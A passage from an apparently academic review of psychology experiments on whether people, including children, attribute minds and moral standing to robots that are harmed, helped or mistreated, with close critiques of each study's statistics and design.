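| Human | Taser | 4.97 | 5.30 | 4.19 | 4.42 |
| Human | Flower | 4.32 | 5.97 | 4.05 | 5.37 |

Across all the pictures, the burn significantly increased perceived pain and perceived mind, while the choice of taser or flower significantly affected neither. The second result seems to count against dyadic completion, since someone offering a flower is not a wrongdoer. But Küster and Swiderska point out that kindness also involves an agent and a patient, so both gestures might lead people to see a mind in the face. A picture of the face without a hand would have helped settle this.

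People also saw more mind in the human face when it was burned, whereas they saw less in Sharon when her boss abused her. Most of the increase in perceived mind came from the human faces. For the robots alone, the burn raised perceived mind by an average of 0.22 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.47 if the eight groups were about equal in size. The robots' perceived pain rose more, by 0.55 points, but with a margin of error of about 0.64. The burn's effects on the two kinds of face did not differ significantly, so it may well have affected both, but the evidence for robots depends heavily on pooling them with humans.

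Moral judgment did not follow perceived pain closely. The burn made no significant difference to how wrong the gesture seemed. When the hand held a taser, participants judged the gesture clearly more wrong if the face was human (2.29) than if it was a robot's (3.63), on a scale where 1 meant definitely wrong and 4 was the midpoint. Empathy for the face statistically accounted for about as much of the burn's effect on perceived mind as perceived pain did. Feeling sorry for an injured face may therefore be enough to make people see more mind in it, whether or not anyone did wrong.

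The flower reduced dehumanization, from about 5.1 to 4.1 for the robots, and Küster and Swiderska take this as support for the dehumanization view. But their scale included items about treating the face as an object or as a means to an end. A person who points a taser at someone arguably treats the victim as an object, so participants may have been describing the attacker's attitude instead of their own.

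### Helping instead of harming

A template with an agent and a patient should also apply to good deeds, where the patient benefits instead of suffering. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down. Versions of the story differed in whether the reader ("you") or the relative acted, and in whether that person repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room.

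Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). When the relative did the work, the repair made no difference. Dyadic completion doesn't easily explain this, because an observer sees the same helper and beneficiary. Ward and colleagues' readers saw more mind in George even though they had only observed the harm to him. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that people notice their own intentions more than other people's. Helpers may also want to believe that their effort helped someone.

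One weakness of the comparison is that the repaired robot worked and the other was still broken, and people may find it easier to imagine pleasure in a working machine. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because those who imagined the relative doing the repair also read about a working robot.

Imagining the repair also led people to attribute more moral rights to HK-12 (p = 0.039) and made them more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked (p = 0.031), but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. If they were reluctant because they now saw the robot as able to feel, we might expect the repair to affect hitting at least as much. Perhaps people already objected to hitting it, or perhaps a robot that can feel pleasure has something to lose by being scrapped, while objections to hitting it depend more on pain. People who imagined acting themselves were somewhat more reluctant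 to hit the robot than observers were, even if they only imagined moving it, so involvement may matter apart from kindness.

In a mediation analysis, perceived pleasure accounted for the effects of helping on moral rights and on reluctance to throw HK-12 away. But Tanibe and colleagues varied only whether the robot was helped and who helped it. If repairing a robot makes people fond of it, that fondness could raise both their ratings of its pleasure and their wish to keep it, without either one causing the other. The sample was also small, about 32 people per story, and on the full set of questions about experience, the effect of helping fell short of significance even among the helpers (p = 0.087).

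### More pain without more mind

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of the effect on robots, in two experiments with 429 and 677 participants. The experiments reused the George story, in which the caretaker, Dr. Richardson, either oils the robot's circuits or, out of envy for its creator, stabs its sensors. Ward and colleagues had described George as having "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing happiness and fear. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that this description had strengthened the effect, so they told half the participants that George had no emotional abilities.

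For the second experiment, they made Dr. Richardson the robot's creator, so that readers would not see the creator as the real victim. He stabbed George because he was bored with maintaining him, and the text now emphasized that he knew his actions were harmful to the robot. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that George could feel pain:

| Experiment | George's description | Oiled | Stabbed |
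|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| 1 | No emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| 2 | Shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| 2 | No emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |

Stabbing increased perceived pain in both experiments, by about 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations (converted from the published F statistics). Both effects were smaller than the smallest that Ward and colleagues had reported, 0.38. The emotional description did not significantly change the effect of stabbing. The effect may have been slightly larger in the second experiment because readers responded to a clearer wrong, or because a text that calls an act harmful to a robot comes close to telling readers that the robot can be hurt.

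Even the highest average rating, 2.95, is more than a point below the midpoint of the scale. Most of the change came from people who disagreed a little less strongly that George could feel pain, and few readers can have been convinced that he was in agony. The burned robot faces received similar ratings. Harm therefore seems mainly to weaken people's disbelief that a robot has a mind.

Wieringa and colleagues also asked about 18 other mental capacities, including fear, hunger, memory and planning. Stabbing had no significant effect on the average of these ratings. They then separated the indirect effect through perceived pain from the direct effect:

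| Experiment | Indirect effect, through pain | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 |

In the first experiment, stabbing raised the pain rating by about 0.3 points, and each extra point of pain went with about 0.43 more points of mind, so the indirect effect through pain was 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.13. The direct effect is negative because, among people who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in him. Both effects were significant in both experiments, and Wieringa and colleagues conclude that harm anthropomorphizes and dehumanizes robots at once. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) reports a similar pattern for liking. Seeing a robot in a harmful situation increased empathy, which made people like it more, but the remaining effect on liking was negative.

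The negative direct effect may be only a by-product of the calculation. Suppose stabbing raises George's pain rating by 0.3 points and changes nothing else people think about his mind. Some participants see minds in machines more readily than others do, so those who rate his pain higher still tend to rate his mind higher, with the same slope of 0.43. The analysis will then report an indirect effect of +0.13 (0.3 × 0.43). Since the total effect is zero, the direct effect has to be −0.13, although nobody in the example has dehumanized the robot.

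This happens because the stabbing changes who gives a particular pain rating. Someone who gives George a 3 after reading about the stabbing might otherwise have given him a 2.7. Someone who gave him a 3 without reading about a stabbing sees minds in machines more readily than she does, so comparing the two does not compare like with like. The actual direct effects, −0.13 in the first experiment and −0.20 in the second, are close to what this explanation predicts. Dehumanization may still occur, but these figures can be explained without it. It is safer to conclude that harm made people slightly more willing to credit a robot with pain and did not noticeably change the rest of its perceived mind.

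### Quick reactions and considered answers

Wieringa and colleagues offer several explanations for the opposite signs. People may play down a victim's mind to justify the harm, or deny a robot's mind because they find a feeling machine eerie. There may also be a dual process like the one McLaughlin and Rose suspected, in which slower reasoning works against an automatic reaction. Participants could take their time answering, so reasoning could have cancelled much of their first impression that George was suffering.

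Earlier research on moral judgment gives this idea some support. When people judged acts that seemed impure but harmless, they saw more victims under time pressure than when they had time to respond. Keijsers and colleagues likewise distinguish implicit from explicit mind perception.

If the dual-process explanation is right, readers who are hurried or have to remember a long number (a common way of imposing cognitive load) should see more mind overall in the stabbed robot than in the oiled one. Readers with time to reflect should see a smaller difference or none. If the negative direct effect is only a by-product of the calculation, the total effect on the other capacities should stay near zero even when readers are hurried.

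Time pressure also makes people careless, which can raise average ratings that are as low as George's. Suppose that careful participants give a robot an average of 1.57 for pain, but one in five participants answers at random, and these random answers average 4. The overall average rises to 0.8 × 1.57 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.06, which could be mistaken for haste making people see more pain. It is therefore more useful to compare harmed and unharmed robots under the same time pressure. Random answers tend to shrink the difference between them, so carelessness could not easily explain an increase in that difference.

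### Correlations between perceived mind and concern

If people attribute feelings to a robot because they see it as wronged, perceived experience and moral concern will be correlated even if nobody's concern depends on a prior belief that robots feel. The survey correlations therefore cannot show that perceived mind produces concern, and neither can a mediation analysis of the same ratings. The problem is worst when people rate a robot's mind only after watching it being abused.

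But these experiments varied harm, not concern itself, so they do not quite show that concern creates perceived mind. The burned faces seemed more capable of pain, although the gestures towards them did not seem significantly more wrong. The effect on perceived mind also looks small. In Wieringa and colleagues' two experiments, stabbing instead of oiling lowered the moral rating of Dr. Richardson's behaviour by 2.8 and 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, but raised perceived pain by only 0.3 and 0.4. If the effect on perceived pain came entirely from moral judgment, each extra point of condemnation would have raised it by less than a fifth of a point.

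The effect of perceived pain on condemnation also looks weak in these experiments. Describing George as emotional raised perceived pain by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, two to three times as much as the stabbing did. Yet people did not judge stabbing the emotional George to be significantly worse. The difference was in the expected direction and nearly significant both times (p = 0.079 and 0.082), so there may be a small effect, but people condemned the stabbing even when they had read that the robot had no emotions.

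Some participants were probably judging Dr. Richardson's character. They thought him much less caring and helpful in general if he stabbed the robot. Stabbing someone else's robot out of envy is also sabotage, whatever the robot feels. When Dr. Richardson was George's creator, condemnation fell slightly, from an average of 2.33 to 2.72 on a scale where 1 is extremely wrong. Some of the concern in the first experiment could therefore have been for the creator, but this is weak evidence because the samples and other parts of the text also differed.

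Experiments that randomly assign descriptions of a robot's feelings avoid the problem of causal direction. Asking people to rate the robot's mind before mentioning any harm would also prevent the harm from raising their ratings, although they might then adjust their moral answers to match those ratings.

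## Comparisons of children and adults

Researchers can also test the accounts by comparing people who see different amounts of mind in the same robot. Young children credit robots with more feeling than adults do. If their objections to hurting robots weaken as they grow up and credit robots with less feeling, that supports the perceived-mind account. If they object as much as before despite this change in belief, that counts against the account.

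Older participants generally show less moral concern for robots. After meeting the robot Robovie, 15-year-olds were less likely than younger children to see it as a being with a mind and a moral claim. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (2015), 14- and 15-year-olds were less likely than 8- and 9-year-olds to judge that hitting a robot violates a moral obligation.

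But children also learn that robots are machines that people build, charge and repair, and this knowledge could lower perceived mind and concern separately. In an invented example, children who have learned this rate a robot at 0.5 for feeling and 1.5 for concern, while the others rate it at 2 and 2.5. If 20% of five-year-olds and 80% of ten-year-olds have learned it, the average rating for feeling falls from 1.7 at age five to 0.8 at age ten, and the average for concern falls from 2.3 to 1.7. Both averages fall even if no child's concern depends on how much they think the robot feels.

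### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

Reinecke and colleagues ran four experiments with 415 children and 156 adults in total. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard two stories about Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. In one story a boy pushed Drew onto the ground, and in the other a boy called him a mean name. The bear served as a control because children often treat toys as if they had minds.

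The children said whether each act hurt Drew, whether the other boy meant to do it and whether he should get in trouble. They also answered the questions about Drew's experience and agency described earlier. The researchers scored the answers from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot", with "a teeny bit" and "a little bit" in between. In the second experiment, 156 US adults answered the same questions online.

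| Rating, 0 to 3 | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Harm | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Punishment | 2.58 | 2.43 | 1.56 | Baseline | 0.37 below boy | 0.93 below boy |

The children attributed almost as much agency to the robot as to the boy, but clearly less experience. For harm, they placed the robot almost exactly halfway between the boy and the bear, and neither difference was quite significant (p = 0.06 for the robot against the boy). *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2021), an earlier conference version of the first three experiments, reports p = 0.055 for the robot against the bear.

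The two versions interpret the children's answers differently. The conference paper places robots in an intermediate category between natural kinds and artifacts, as the new ontological category hypothesis predicts. The later paper says that robots seem closer to humans than to toys early in childhood. The agency and punishment ratings support the later interpretation, but the harm ratings do not support one over the other. When Reinecke and colleagues analysed only whether children answered yes or no, answers about harm and punishment did not differ significantly between the three characters. The differences in the table therefore depend on children being able to tell "a little bit" from "a lot".

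The adults denied that the robot could feel, almost as firmly as they denied it of the bear. They also thought the robot and the bear were about equally unhurt. Among adults, perceived experience strongly predicted perceived harm (coefficient 0.77), while agency did not (−0.14). This is a weak test of the perceived-mind account, because saying that a push hurt Drew is close to saying that Drew can feel, and because someone can believe that a robot is hurt without caring about it.

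### What adults would punish

Punishment was the only moral question the adults answered about the acts, and their answers followed a different pattern. They wanted only 0.37 points less punishment for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the boy, although they rated the robot 2.29 points lower for experience. For the bear, which they thought felt about as little as the robot, the difference in punishment was 0.93 points.

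Reinecke and colleagues compared the robot and the bear separately with the boy but did not report a direct test of the robot against the bear. Their published figures can be used to approximate one. The robot's advantage over the bear is 0.93 − 0.37 = 0.56 points. If the three groups were similar in size and spread, the standard error of this difference is about 0.19, as it is for the other two comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.19 to 0.93, so the difference is probably real.

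Perceived agency can explain why adults wanted more punishment for bullying the robot than for bullying the bear, but perceived experience cannot, because the robot and the bear scored almost the same on experience. Adults rated the robot's agency 0.70 points below the boy's and the bear's 2.15 points below, a gap about three times as large. The gap in punishment was two and a half times as large for the bear as for the robot. A robot that communicates and remembers may seem able to take part in a social exchange, which makes calling it names look like bullying, whereas calling a teddy bear names looks more like play. Adults could then want to punish the bully without thinking that the robot has moral standing.

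The robot's price is another possible explanation for why adults punished mistreatment of the robot more than mistreatment of the bear. A humanoid robot costs far more than a toy bear, and a child who knocks one over may break something that belongs to somebody else. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been thinking of property damage. This is less likely to be the full explanation because some of the acts were name-calling, which can't break anything, and the results did not meaningfully differ between physical and non-physical acts in all three experiments of the conference version. But that version analysed only harm, permissibility and perceived mind, not punishment. If price explains the difference in punishment, that difference should disappear when the act is an insult.

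Category could also explain the result, if adults regard robots as a kind that ranks above toys and below people. With only three characters, almost any property that ranks the boy first, the robot second and the bear last will fit. Agency has the advantage that the adults rated it, and their ratings match the size of the differences as well as their order. Testing a second robot that is equally expensive but cannot plan, remember or communicate would help separate the explanations. If adults care about agency, they should want less punishment for pushing this robot than for pushing the first.

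The punishment ratings also complicate the argument from age. Children rated the robot about 0.7 points below the boy on experience, and adults rated it about 2.3 points below. The corresponding gap in punishment grew only from 0.15 to 0.37, and the margin of error on that 0.22 increase is more than half a point. Perceived experience therefore fell sharply without a clear fall in concern, as measured by punishment. The drop in perceived harm is less informative, for the reason given above.

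### Growing up and changing one's mind about robots

The third experiment measured moral concern more directly. Reinecke and colleagues told 148 children aged 5 to 10 all three versions of the stories and asked whether each act was okay or not okay, and how much so. They dropped the question about harm because a person can think that something suffers without caring that it does. They also cut the questions about mind to four: two about agency (telling right from wrong and self-control) and two about experience (hunger and fear).

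Participants rated mistreating the robot 0.31 points more acceptable than mistreating the boy, and mistreating the bear 1.14 points more acceptable. Relative to the boy, concern for the robot fell with age, as did the robot's perceived agency and especially its perceived experience. Older children also wanted less punishment for mistreating the robot. These trends are the best evidence that perceived mind and concern decline together.

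The conference version made the trend in concern look more certain than it is. Its main test of age had 18,546 degrees of freedom, but 152 children judging two acts against three characters can give only 912 answers. The analysis seems to have counted each answer about 20 times. In the later version, the t statistic for the robot drops from 9.5 to 2.6, which is still significant but not unusually strong evidence.

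Children who attributed more experience to a character objected more to its mistreatment. The coefficient was 0.24 for experience and 0.13 for agency, and Reinecke and colleagues call experience the stronger predictor. Experience may well matter more, but this experiment does not establish that it does. They do not report a test of the difference between the coefficients. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.11 would have a margin of error of about 0.12. The real margin is probably wider, because children who see more experience in a character also tend to see more agency in it. The simple correlations in the conference version were closer together, at 0.52 for experience and 0.48 for agency.

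These coefficients could reflect only differences between boys, robots and bears, as in the surveys of many beings. Reinecke and colleagues do not state whether they controlled for the character, but their analysis's degrees of freedom match those of a model that does. If they did, the result also reflects differences between children's views of the same character.

The declines in perceived mind are large enough to account for the decline in concern. For each unit of age in the analysis, the robot lost 0.34 points of experience and 0.22 points of agency relative to the boy. If all the coefficients are in scale points, these losses predict a fall in concern of

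0.34 × 0.24 + 0.22 × 0.13 = 0.11 points.

The actual fall was 0.10, as we would expect if children became less concerned because they saw less mind in robots. But the calculation treats the two coefficients as effects of perceived mind on concern, and a child's growing knowledge of machines could have produced them instead.

Hunger made up half of the experience score, and older children know more about what living bodies need. Some of the decline in experience with age may therefore reflect greater knowledge of biology, even if children's views of how easily the robot is frightened do not change. Separate results for fear would show how much of the decline this explains.

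Reinecke and colleagues also note that they cannot tell whether children who answered "not okay" thought the robot mattered for its own sake. The answers are therefore evidence of moral concern, but not necessarily of a belief that the robot has moral standing.

Teaching children about robots could help separate the effect of knowing about machines from other changes that come with age. Researchers could randomly assign some seven-year-olds to learn how a robot works and the rest to learn about something else. If concern fell only in children whom the lesson convinced that the robot was less able to feel, knowledge of the category would appear to reduce concern by reducing perceived mind. If concern fell just as much in children who still thought the robot could feel, the category itself would probably matter to them.

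### Concern for animals changes without a change in perceived mind

Children's judgments about animals show that moral concern can differ with age even when perceived mind does not. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 85% of adults chose the person. Among children, 35% chose the person, 28% chose the dog, and the rest could not decide. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of children chose the dogs, while 61% of adults chose the person.

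Yet children and adults had similar views of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are, and of how much each can feel pain, sadness and fear. Wilks et al. suggest that people learn a strong preference for humans from their society, probably during adolescence. In a second study, participants said which boat a man who always does the right thing would save. The difference between children and adults was similar, which makes it less likely that the children were only expressing a fondness for dogs.

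Adults may care less about robots than children do simply because they have learned to put humans first, however much mind they see in robots. The comparison of children with adults is therefore weaker support for the perceived-mind account than it first appears. But preference for humans over dogs or pigs did not rise significantly between the ages of 5 and 9, while concern for the robot fell over nearly the same ages. A preference for humans that develops later cannot easily explain that fall.

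The animal study also gives little support to the idea that experience matters most. Participants who saw a larger difference in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but the perceived difference in ability to feel did not significantly predict their choices. Perhaps participants agreed that dogs feel a great deal, so their ratings of feeling varied too little to predict anything. Rescue choices may also depend more on intelligence than judgments about hitting or name-calling do. Similarly, in the 2007 survey, decisions to save a character from destruction were related to both dimensions of mind.

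### Sharing tokens with a robot and a rock

Children give up nothing by saying that it is wrong to push a robot, so Reinecke and colleagues used a Dictator Game for the fourth experiment. In this game, one player decides alone how to divide something valuable. Each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens and could give any number to the boy, robot, bear or rock in question. They could exchange the tokens they kept for a prize.

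The researchers expected the boy to receive the most tokens, followed by the robot and then the bear and the rock. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the six pairwise differences were reliable. Children gave more tokens to the boy and to the robot than to the rock. They did not reliably favour the boy over the robot, or the robot over the bear. The punishment ratings suggested that the robot ranks above artifacts, but the token results support this only in the comparison with the rock.

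Perceived mind predicted giving even after the researchers controlled for the recipient. The coefficient was 0.11 for agency and 0.12 for experience, with p-values just below 0.034 and 0.045. So children who saw more mind in the robot tended to share more with it. Experience did not predict giving meaningfully better than agency. With age, children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock relative to the boy, and the decline was largest for the rock.

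The children made every decision in front of an experimenter, which Reinecke and colleagues think may have made them more generous. This could have hidden differences between the recipients, because a child who gives everybody one token to avoid seeming mean will also give one to a rock. Letting children put their tokens in a sealed envelope would reduce the pressure to seem generous. The experimenter's presence might also have affected the earlier judgments, since a six-year-old may expect an adult to disapprove of pushing anyone, including a toy.

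The game also tests whether children will give something up for a robot, not whether they think it wrong to harm one. A child may think that nobody should push a robot and still see no point in giving it a token, since it cannot enjoy a prize. Reinecke and colleagues cite other sharing studies in which a robot's likeability and usefulness affected how much people gave.

### Robots between living things and objects

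The comparison with a boy, a bear and a rock leaves out animals and other robots. Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) included both in *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects*. They showed living beings (including a child and a dog), robots and objects to 126 Australian children aged 4 to 10. The children judged how acceptable it was to harm each one by placing a box over it. They considered harming robots worse than harming objects, but less bad than harming living beings.

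The new ontological category hypothesis predicts this ranking, since it places robots above ordinary artifacts. The perceived-mind account also predicts it if children think robots feel less than animals and more than objects. The age trends are more informative. Older children found harming objects and animal-like robots more acceptable than younger children did, but concern for living beings and humanoid robots did not change with age.

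The steady concern for humanoid robots conflicts with the decline that Reinecke and colleagues found in their third experiment. The difference may be due to chance, because that decline was small and Sommer and colleagues had fewer participants. The acts also differed. Putting a box over the head of anything with a human face may seem unkind, while judgments about pushing depend more on whether the victim can be hurt. Reinecke and colleagues tested only children in the United States and Canada and used still pictures of a single humanoid robot, so they recommend repeating the work with a robot that is physically present.

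If the difference between the two kinds of robot is real, general knowledge about machines cannot explain it alone, because a child who learns that no robot can feel should become less concerned about both animal-like and humanoid robots. Perhaps older children come to see a robot dog as a toy but remain unsure about a humanoid robot. They might also still see more feeling in the humanoid robot, which would fit the perceived-mind account. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to compare how perceived mind changes with age for both kinds of robot.

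The ranking also depends on what someone does to the being. As Wilks et al. point out, the children in the study by Sommer and colleagues thought that harming a dog was as wrong as harming a child, but that giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. The children therefore did not apply a single scale of moral worth to every act.

Some favouritism towards humans may appear well before adulthood. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, gave Chinese preschoolers dilemmas in which they could press a switch to divert a vehicle from humans onto other humans, or from robots onto other robots. The first study, with 36 children averaging 5.7 years old, used characters who had kept or broken everyday rules, such as waiting in line. The children rated their decisions about equally appropriate for humans and robots.

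The second study used characters who had behaved morally or immorally. Children thought saving an immoral human was more appropriate than saving an immoral robot, but they did not distinguish between moral humans and moral robots. They also seemed to intervene more often when humans were in danger, though this depended on the statistical model. Since Zeng and colleagues did not measure whether the children thought the robots could suffer, the difference could reflect either perceived mind or ontological category. No child had to choose between a human and a robot. The contrast between the two studies was not statistically significant.

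### Pretence as an explanation

Children may be playing along with a story when they say that a robot is hurt, as they do when they say that a bear in a picture book is sad. The toy bear's ratings in the first experiment give some reason to suspect this. Children gave it 1.25 points for experience and 2.04 for harm, although Reinecke and colleagues doubt that children really think toys are sentient. If older participants played along less, perceived mind and concern would both fall with age even if beliefs stayed the same.

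Reinecke and colleagues reply that the children gave a similar pattern of answers about the boy, and that they were surely not pretending that other children have feelings. This is a weak defence, because a child can answer one question sincerely and the next in play. The token game was partly meant to provide stronger evidence. A child who is only pretending that a rock matters should keep her tokens to get a better prize. Some children gave tokens to the rock anyway, but the researchers concede that the game did not fully remove the concern about pretence. Some children may have sincerely cared about the rock, but a child may also give up a token to continue a game of pretend, especially with an adult watching.

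Ratings of the bear and the rock can serve as a rough measure of pretence. Between the children in the first experiment and the adults in the second, perceived experience fell by 1.41 points for the robot (from 1.75 to 0.34) and by 0.96 for the bear (from 1.25 to 0.29), about two thirds as much. The proportion was similar among children alone in the fourth experiment, where the age coefficient for experience, relative to the boy, was −0.32 for the robot, −0.21 for the bear and −0.18 for the rock. If the bear's decline reflects fading pretence and the same amount of pretence applied to the robot, only the remaining third of the robot's decline would reflect a change in beliefs about robots.

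That third could be too low because children are more likely to pretend with toy bears than with robots, so subtracting the bear's whole decline may remove some sincere beliefs about the robot. It could also be too high, because the adults' rating of the bear was near zero and had little room to fall.

Pretence is a weaker explanation for the agency ratings. Children rated the robot 1.29 points above the bear, and adults rated it 1.44 points above. Adults have no obvious reason to play along, so they presumably believe that a robot can remember and plan in a way that a stuffed toy cannot. The children answered similarly, so their answers are probably sincere, at least in part. Their answers about the robot's feelings are more doubtful, and the argument from age depends mainly on them. Asking children whether the robot is really afraid or only afraid in the story would directly test whether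 those answers are sincere.

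## What people say after meeting a robot, and the reasons they give

In 2010, Severson studied 52 children aged 7 or 10 who had played with Pleo, a robot dinosaur. Whenever a child said Pleo had some quality, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it did. Two later accounts of her results disagree. Kahn and colleagues report that the question revealed pretence about comparison objects, such as a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, a dissertation by Solace Shen, reports that children pretended about as little with the stuffed animal as with the robot. If Shen's account is right, the answers about Pleo were probably sincere, but there is no evidence that the question would have detected pretence.

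Severson's participants had also spent time with the robot, whereas most people in the studies described so far had only read about one or seen a picture. Interviewing people after they meet a robot is slow, and the samples are small, but the interviewer can ask why an act was wrong.

### Robovie's protest

The 90 children who met Robovie (30 each aged 9, 12 and 15) spent 15 minutes with it. They shook its hand and toured an aquarium with it, and most hugged it when it asked. Two people in the next room controlled its speech and movements. During a guessing game, an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that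 the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

An interview of about 50 minutes followed. These are the percentages of children who gave each answer:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
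| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| It should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all of them said it would be all right to put a broom there. Their answers about Robovie fell roughly halfway between the two.

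The figure for feelings is hard to interpret because Robovie, following its script, had just told the children that it had feelings. Children appealed to welfare about as often for Robovie (50%) as for a person (55%), but to fairness much more often for Robovie (35% against 10%). Robovie's objections to the closet had included unfairness, so some children were probably repeating its argument. A group that saw Robovie go into the closet silently would have shown how much of the concern depended on the protest.

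The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots as characters, much as a theatre audience follows King Lear without mistaking the actor for the king. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views for about an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and that they behaved towards Robovie in ways that matched what they said. The second point is weak, since a child who is playing along will also hug the robot. The children's beliefs about how Robovie worked are better evidence. When the interviewer mentioned another child's suspicion that someone at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, 81% explicitly disagreed. They were mistaken, but most of the children evidently did not see Robovie as a puppet.

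### How many children objected for Robovie's sake

Kahn and colleagues counted a child's objection to the closet as moral only if it met three conditions, following a tradition in developmental psychology associated with Elliot Turiel. The child had to say that the act was not all right, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. For Robovie, 31% of the children met all three conditions, compared with 74% for a person.

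The figure for a person shows how strict the conditions are. Almost every child objected to shutting a person in a closet, presumably on moral grounds, yet only 74 / 98 = 76% of those who objected met the conditions. If the same share of moral objections met them for Robovie, the true figure would be about 31 / 0.76 = 41%. A simpler count gives a similar result, since 44% of the children cited fairness to Robovie or its well-being. So most of the 54% who objected to the closet probably did so at least partly for Robovie's sake.

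The perceived-mind account, however, does not easily explain the children's judgments about fairness. While 88% of the children agreed with Robovie that stopping its turn was unfair, only 60% clearly said that it had feelings. So at least 28% thought stopping its turn was unfair without clearly saying that it had feelings. They may have thought that the rules of a game protect every player, even one without feelings.

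The answers about selling Robovie raise the opposite difficulty. If 60% of the children thought it had feelings and only 11% ruled out selling it, at least 49% thought it had feelings but did not rule out selling it. Their answers contradict the strong version of the perceived-mind account. They contradict the milder version only if these children also thought that being sold would make Robovie suffer, which the interview did not cover.

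The children's answers about selling also changed with the seller. The interviewer described aliens who came to an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. In this story, 63% of the children said it was not all right for the aliens to sell the robots. At least 52% objected to a sale by aliens but did not rule out a sale by a person. In the same story, 72% objected to making Robovie a maid, and 79% objected to crushing it for recycling.

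Kahn and colleagues designed the alien story to exclude human interests, but it also changed who had a claim to the robots, because aliens who land on a planet and sell what they find there look like thieves or kidnappers. The wording of the questions also differed. The interviewer asked whether a person "can" sell Robovie, which a child may take as a question about the law, but asked whether it was "all right" for aliens to sell the robots. Either way, these answers don't fit a simple rule that robots are the kind of thing anyone may sell.

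### Children who saw little mind but strong moral claims

Kahn and colleagues added up each child's answers to make scales. The mind scale had four questions, on intelligence, interest in the aquarium, sadness and feelings, and the moral scale had 14. They then used cluster analysis, a method for grouping people with similar answers, and found four groups:

| Group | Children | Mind score, out of 4 | Moral score, out of 14 |
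|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 29 | 3.90 | 11.43 |
| High mind, moderate moral | 28 | 3.39 | 7.55 |
| Low on both | 25 | 1.04 | 2.32 |
| Low mind, high moral | 8 | 1.63 | 10.31 |

If mind and moral scores were unrelated within each group, these averages would imply a correlation of about 0.6 across all 90 children. Differences between kinds of being cannot have produced this substantial correlation, because the children all judged the same robot. But the 28 children in the second row saw nearly as much mind in Robovie as those in the first and scored almost four points lower on the moral scale. The eight children in the last row are the clearest exceptions to the perceived-mind account, but their group may be an artifact of the method, which sorted children by these same answers and tends to find distinct groups even in fairly noisy data.

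Of the thirty 15-year-olds, 14 were in the group that scored low on both scales, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. The oldest children's lower average scores therefore partly reflect teenagers who rejected nearly everything, both the robot's mind and the moral claims, while many others answered much as the younger children did.

### Robot dogs and stuffed dogs

Sony's robot dog AIBO could not argue against its mistreatment, so children who objected to it were not repeating the robot's arguments. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 playing with AIBO for 45 minutes and with a live Australian Shepherd for 45 minutes. The children prodded AIBO and picked it up as if it were an object, but they were no more likely to say it was okay to hit AIBO than the live dog. Averaged over five moral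 questions, 76% of the children granted moral standing to AIBO and 86% to the live dog.

The children gave those moral answers much more often than they attributed a mind to AIBO. Shen reports that only 21% said AIBO was alive, and on average 56% credited it with abilities such as seeing or feeling happy. Some of the 76% who said "not OK" must therefore have had another reason. When answering the garbage question described earlier, they may have been thinking of the waste, since AIBO cost about $1,500, or worrying that their parents would be angry.

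Friedman, Kahn and Hagman found a very different pattern among adults who owned an AIBO when they analysed more than 3,000 posts in online discussion forums in 2003. Their figures were 60% for statements that AIBO had mental states and only 12% for statements that it had moral standing, such as having rights, deserving respect or being to blame for something. Taken at face value, this suggests that people can see a mind in a robot every day and feel little moral concern for it.

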